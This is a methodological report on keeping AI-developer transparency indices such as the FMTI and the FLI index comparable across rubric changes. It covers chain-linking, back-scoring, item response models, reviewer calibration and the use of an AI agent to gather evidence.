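In double scoring, the publisher grades one year's evidence under both the old and the new rubric. Chain-linking then uses that overlap to join the two series. The hypothetical developer's documents score 60 under the old rubric and 40 under the new one, and a year later it scores 50 under the new one. The publisher can continue the old series by adding the difference between the two scores in the overlap year:

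linked score = 50 + (60 − 40) = 70

Or it can multiply by their ratio:

linked score = 50 × (60 ÷ 40) = 75

Both results show the improvement that the published fall from 60 to 50 had hidden, but they differ in its size. Adding assumes that the new rubric lowers every developer's score by the same number of points, while multiplying assumes that it lowers every score by the same percentage.

Multiplying fails more easily than adding. A later score of 80 would become 120 out of 100, and a developer's scores couldn't be linked if it had a zero in the overlap year. Zeros could easily occur within one domain, since Mistral and Midjourney both scored zero in 2025 for the resources that go into a model. Adding works from zero, although it can also push a high score past 100. The publisher can avoid most of these problems by converting old scores to the new scale instead, so that the old 60 becomes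 40 and the new scores stay as published.

Each developer needs its own link, because a revision affects their scores differently. Suppose a second developer scores 30 under both rubrics and again the next year. The average gap between the rubrics for the two developers is 10 points. If the publisher adds 10 to everyone's new score, the first developer gets 60 and appears not to have improved, while the second gets 40 and appears to have gained 10 points, although its score didn't change. A newcomer has no score in the overlap year, so its series can start only with the first edition that scores it.

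Errors also build up if a publisher revises its rubric often. If each link is off by about 3 points in a random direction, a series with four links is off by about 6 points.

Double scoring the 2025 FMTI would have meant applying the 91 discarded or rewritten indicators to 13 companies, which adds 1,183 decisions. The burden on companies would have been a bigger problem, because scoring both rubrics fairly would have required asking up to 191 questions, and only seven of 23 companies agreed to answer 100. Double scoring works better for an index whose researchers gather public evidence themselves, as the World Bank's staff could do for part of Doing Business.

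### Regrading old evidence

Back-scoring produces the same kind of number as double scoring, but the publisher can do it after the revision by giving graders the new rubric and the evidence saved from the earlier edition.

The method fails where nobody asked for the information at the time. Suppose a developer's 2024 report clearly meets 38 of 100 new indicators and clearly fails 42, and the other 20 concern things that the index didn't ask about that year. The developer's back-score is then a range:

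clear passes ≤ back-score ≤ clear passes + indicators nobody asked about

Here the range is 38 to 58. A score of 62 in the next edition would mean the developer has become more open, a score of 30 would mean it has become less open, and a score of 45 could mean either. A publisher that counts all 20 unknowns as failures will tend to find progress that didn't happen.

The FMTI would have many unknowns. According to Wan and colleagues, only company-written reports earned points on 59 percent of the upstream indicators, 17 percent of the model indicators and 22 percent of the downstream ones. That is about 33 of the 100 indicators. Public documents can't replace a company's answer on topics like these. In addition, 55 of the 2025 indicators were completely new.

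A smaller exercise would avoid most of this problem. The team created 36 of the 2025 indicators by modifying, splitting or merging older ones, so the 2024 reports should have something relevant to nearly all of them. Scoring the nine returning developers' 2024 reports on those 36 would take 324 decisions, a quarter of the number in a normal edition. Adding the nine unchanged indicators would allow a comparison on 45 indicators, where one changed answer moves a developer's score by 2.2 points, instead of 11 with the unchanged indicators alone.

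Back-scores would probably still come out a little low. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their first scores. They also discussed their scores with the team in 2024, but under the old criteria, so they had no reason to add details that only the new criteria require. The team could check how much this matters by also comparing the back-scores with the 2025 scores from before the companies responded. Those initial scores averaged about 31 across all 13 companies, compared with a final average of 41.

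### Using AI agents to cut the cost

Collecting and grading evidence for the FMTI takes months of expert time, which is a large part of why publishers rarely regrade anything. In 2025, the FMTI team used an AI agent to help search for evidence on six companies, partly to test whether AI could do some of this work.

The agent was built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, it received the definition, the grading notes and a sample answer. It could run up to ten web searches, restricted to the company's own sites and pages, and read the PDFs it found. It then returned the evidence, a list of what was missing, a score and a justification. Annotators compared the information it found with what human researchers had found for the same company.

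| Average number of indicators per company | Agent missed information that people found | Agent found information that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All | 8 | 13 |

The agent did best on downstream topics, where the facts are scattered over many web pages. It did worst on upstream topics, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the need to read a few long documents in depth. Separating its relevant findings from irrelevant ones often took expert knowledge.

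These results are encouraging for searching but are weaker evidence about regrading. To regrade an old report, an agent has to read one long document closely and judge whether it meets a precise requirement, which resembles the upstream work more than the downstream work. The agent proposed scores, but the team decided every published score itself, and the paper doesn't report how often the agent's scores matched the team's.

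The team could test this with little extra work because it already has 1,300 final decisions from 2025. An agent could grade the same reports without seeing those decisions. If it agreed with them about as often as the two human scorers first agreed with each other (89 percent), it could grade the 2024 reports under the new rubric, and people could check a random sample and all the borderline cases. Newer models would probably do better than the one in the test, since the Future of Life Institute's 2026 report describes much more capable successors to Claude 4.

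An agent can also make scores less comparable. If it finds extra information on 13 indicators, and that information adds six points, the company's score rises without any new disclosure. To avoid this, the publisher would need to run the same agent on saved documents from both years. It should also keep the model fixed, because a newer model might apply the same criterion more strictly. An open-weight model is safer, since a developer can withdraw a model it offers only as a service.

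Using one graded company's model to assess all of them creates a conflict of interest. The test shows no obvious sign of favoritism. For Anthropic, the agent missed information on nine indicators and found extra information on 13, close to the averages for all six companies. But one company is too few to settle the question. A publisher could use models from two competing developers and check where they disagree.

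### Estimating difficulty and openness together

An item response model is a statistical method from educational testing. It treats each result as a contest between how open a developer is and how difficult the indicator is:

chance of earning the point = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (openness − difficulty)))

A developer whose openness equals an indicator's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of meeting it. The number a controls how sharply that chance rises with openness, and each indicator has its own. When a is 1, a developer one unit above the indicator's difficulty has a 73 percent chance, and one a unit below has a 27 percent chance. A computer searches for the values of openness, difficulty and a that best fit all the results at once. A developer that meets 40 hard indicators can then rank above one that meets 50 easy ones.

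*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind to put AI systems and the tests that measure them, called benchmarks, on one scale. Companies replace benchmarks when systems start to get nearly everything right, so old and new systems have often taken different ones. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which takes a few seconds. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of an easy benchmark called WinoGrande. GPT-4 from March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

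The predictions wouldn't change if every capability and every difficulty rose by the same amount, so Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point by choosing one benchmark as the reference. Models tested on several benchmarks then connect the other benchmarks to it. This works because a model stays the same from one test to the next.

An index is meant to measure how much developers change from year to year, so returning developers can't be used to link two editions of the FMTI. Only the nine indicators common to both editions can link them, and a more sophisticated model would still depend on the answers to those nine.

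The other obstacle is the small number of developers. The 2025 FMTI has 1,300 results, almost as many as the benchmark study, but only 13 yes-or-no results for each indicator. The benchmark study has an average of about 35 scores per benchmark, and each score already summarizes many questions. On one FMTI indicator, for example, seven of the 13 companies listed the capabilities they had trained for. If the 13 were a random sample of similar developers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 77 percent, so the indicator might be fairly hard or fairly easy.

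The model can't estimate a difficulty for indicators that every company met or every company missed. In 2025, every company met four of the indicators, and none met the one for disclosing how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The results fit best if the first four are infinitely easy and the last is infinitely hard. Statisticians deal with this by adding a rule that pulls extreme values toward the middle, but the estimates for these indicators then mostly reflect the rule.

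Ho and colleagues have far more data than the FMTI does, but they think their model still probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models do well on them yet. OECD guidance also advises against related statistical methods when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators.

A single scale may not suit the companies either. Anthropic and OpenAI fit one well, since Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met. Google and Amazon don't, because Google met ten indicators that Amazon missed and Amazon met eight that Google missed, though their totals are only two points apart. It would be hard to say which is more open without deciding which indicators matter more.

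An item response model might become worthwhile if an index covered a hundred or more companies. With about a dozen, it would make the results look more precise than the data can support.

### Keeping expert graders consistent

Because FLI's reviewers grade whole domains, the publisher has to find out whether the graders themselves have become stricter.

The simplest check uses only reviewers who graded the same domain in both editions:

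change = average of (new grade − old grade) over returning reviewers

Suppose three reviewers give a company 3.0, 2.0 and 2.0 in one edition, for an average of 2.33. In the next edition, a new reviewer who gives 1.0 replaces the one who gave 3.0, and the other two repeat their grades. The published average falls to 1.67, but the average change among returning reviewers is zero. Calculating that change requires no extra grading, although it can't detect whether the panel has become stricter as a group.

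V-Dem, a research project that rates democracy around the world, has gone much further. It has recruited more than 5,000 experts, most of whom know only one country well. Two of them may choose different answers for the same level of election violence because they understand a word like "somewhat" differently. V-Dem combines several methods to detect this:

- About 600 experts have rated more than one country, which shows how their standards compare with those of other experts.
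- Experts on the period before 1900 also rate about 20 later years, which other experts have rated too.
- Since the tenth version of the dataset, new experts have rated selected past years, such as 1925 and 1950. V-Dem uses these ratings only to learn how each expert uses the scale.
- Experts rate descriptions of hypothetical countries, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone sees the same facts, so differences in their ratings must come from the raters.

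V-Dem then feeds all these ratings into item response models. A panel of seven reviewers is too small for that, but a publisher could use hypothetical cases with simple subtraction. It would write short files on two fictional companies and have the reviewers grade them in every edition:

adjusted change = change in the real company's grade − change in the average grade of the fictional companies

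If a real company's score falls from 2.0 to 1.5 while the fictional companies' scores fall from 2.0 to 1.7, stricter grading explains 0.3 of the real company's drop, and changes at the company explain the other 0.2. A reviewer who grades nine companies in six domains gives 54 grades, and two fictional companies would add 12. The publisher could reduce the extra grading by giving each reviewer a random selection of the fictional companies, as V-Dem usually does with its vignettes.

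The files should describe how capable each fictional company's model is, because reviewers may expect more as models become more dangerous. If a fictional company's model and precautions are the same in both editions but its grade is lower in the second, the reviewers' standard has changed.

Reviewers may remember a fictional company and repeat their old grade, which would make the panel look more consistent than it is. Changing the names and the order helps a little. The cases will also become outdated, because a file written in 2026 won't mention practices that become normal by 2028. And with three reviewers in a domain, one person's change of mind can shift the correction by a third of a letter grade or more, so the publisher should apply it to the average of all companies before relying on it for any single company.

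### What to print next to the scores

Without regrading anything, the publisher can report the average for developers scored in both editions alongside the average for all developers. For the 2025 FMTI, this would have shown a 6-point fall among developers in both editions alongside the 17-point fall in the overall average.

An index can also publish a complete map from old indicators to new ones. Wan and colleagues chart how many indicators they kept, changed, split or merged, but readers also need to see which ones and what happened to each. One entry might record that the indicators on basic model properties were merged, and that a developer with unchanged documents could lose four points as a result. A change log should cover everything else that can affect a score, including new survey questions, new graders and indicators that move between domains.

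The OECD handbook suggests keeping an index's weights fixed when the aim is to follow a development over time, and changing them when the aim is to define best practice or set priorities. AI Lab Watch changed its weights. An index with both aims can publish two totals, one using the current weights and one using the previous edition's, as long as the categories haven't changed.

When the publisher can't connect two editions, it should declare a break in series. The handbook observes that neither the public nor policymakers generally read methodological notes, so most of them will miss a footnote. It is better to leave a gap in the chart's line and omit the older average from the press release.

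Publishing only ranks would leave out how safe or transparent each company is, although ranks look comparable under any rubric. If every company stopped disclosing its energy use, the order could stay the same.

### A frozen core and a part that changes

A serious drawback of keeping old criteria for the sake of comparison is that an index may end up measuring things that no longer matter. The 2023 FMTI rubric was already out of date by 2025. A good score that can't be compared with earlier years is more useful than an outdated one that can.

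A publisher could keep part of its rubric fixed, for example by freezing 30 of 100 indicators for five years and revising the other 70 whenever it likes. It would use the score on the 30 fixed indicators to compare years and the full score to describe companies today. This is similar to the stable second index that Morck and Shou proposed for Doing Business.

Good candidates for the core are facts that almost any future model will have, such as the computing power used in training, the hardware, the energy use and whether anyone can download the weights. Together, the core indicators should cover all three domains. Some companies should meet each indicator and some should fail it, because an indicator that everyone already meets can only show decline. With 30 indicators, one changed answer moves a developer's core score by 3.3 points, which is still coarse but much better than 11.

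Developers would know that the core is fixed and could concentrate on it. Suppose a developer meets 12 of the 30 core indicators and 28 of the other 70, or 40 percent of each. Its staff then work on the core and neglect the rest. The next year it meets 24 core indicators and 21 of the others. Its core score has doubled from 40 to 80 percent, while its total has risen only from 40 to 45 percent. A chart of core scores alone would greatly exaggerate the developer's progress.

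A mild form of this has already appeared in the FMTI, where IBM's 2025 answers closely followed the team's samples. Those answers still contain real information, and a company's energy disclosure informs readers even if the company made it to raise its score. Optimizing for the core is therefore less harmful in a transparency index than in one that grades safety, where a company could improve its grade by publishing a whistleblower policy without making whistleblowers any safer.

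Exam boards protect their repeated questions by keeping them secret. An index can't do this if it asks companies to report on every indicator, and secret criteria would conflict with a demand for openness. But the publisher can compare each developer's progress on the core with its progress on the other indicators. In the example, the developer gained 40 percentage points on the core and lost 10 on the rest. A gap that large is at least worth investigating, but some of the loss could come from revised criteria, so the publisher would have to back-score the revisable part before blaming the developer.

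The publisher could also rotate the core, replacing ten of the 30 indicators in each edition so that each indicator stays for three. Consecutive editions would share 20 indicators, and editions two apart would share ten. Developers would have less time to specialize, but longer trends would again depend on a chain of links, each with its own error.

A fixed core of criteria with an end date seems the better choice for the FMTI, because so few developers remain in the index that every link is unreliable. The team could announce that the core will last five years, then score the final year under both the old core and its replacement. If nearly every developer meets the core criteria before then, the team should end the series early.

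### What each index could do with the data it has

The FMTI team has the most options. It has scores for every indicator in all three editions, so it could immediately publish the comparison of nine developers on nine indicators. It also has the 2024 reports and its own mapping of old indicators to new ones, which are enough to make the 324 decisions on modified, split and merged indicators. An agent could do a first pass on those decisions. For the 55 new indicators, the team could give a range at best, and leaving most of them out would be more honest.

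FLI can't compare common indicators, because its reviewers never graded them separately. But it has each reviewer's grades, and six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served on the previous panel. It could publish the average change in returning reviewers' grades for each domain, if enough of them graded that domain to protect their confidentiality.

The Future of Life Institute also archives the evidence in its grading sheets, so it could ask the current panel to regrade a few companies from Winter 2025. Robert Trager, the only new member in 2026, could grade those older sheets, as new V-Dem experts rate past years. Fictional companies would help keep scores comparable only from the edition that introduces them onward.

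AI Lab Watch has had no updates since September 2025, so it has no later scores to keep comparable. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were on both scorecards. Because Stein-Perlman relied mostly on public documents, someone could collect archived copies from spring 2024 and score them with the 2025 criteria. Many of his scores were judgment calls, so an outsider would have to score both years rather than compare new 2024 scores with his published 2025 scores. His tracker of companies' safety research doesn't need rescoring because it is a list of publications, and FLI has already extended it with newer research and more companies for its own index.
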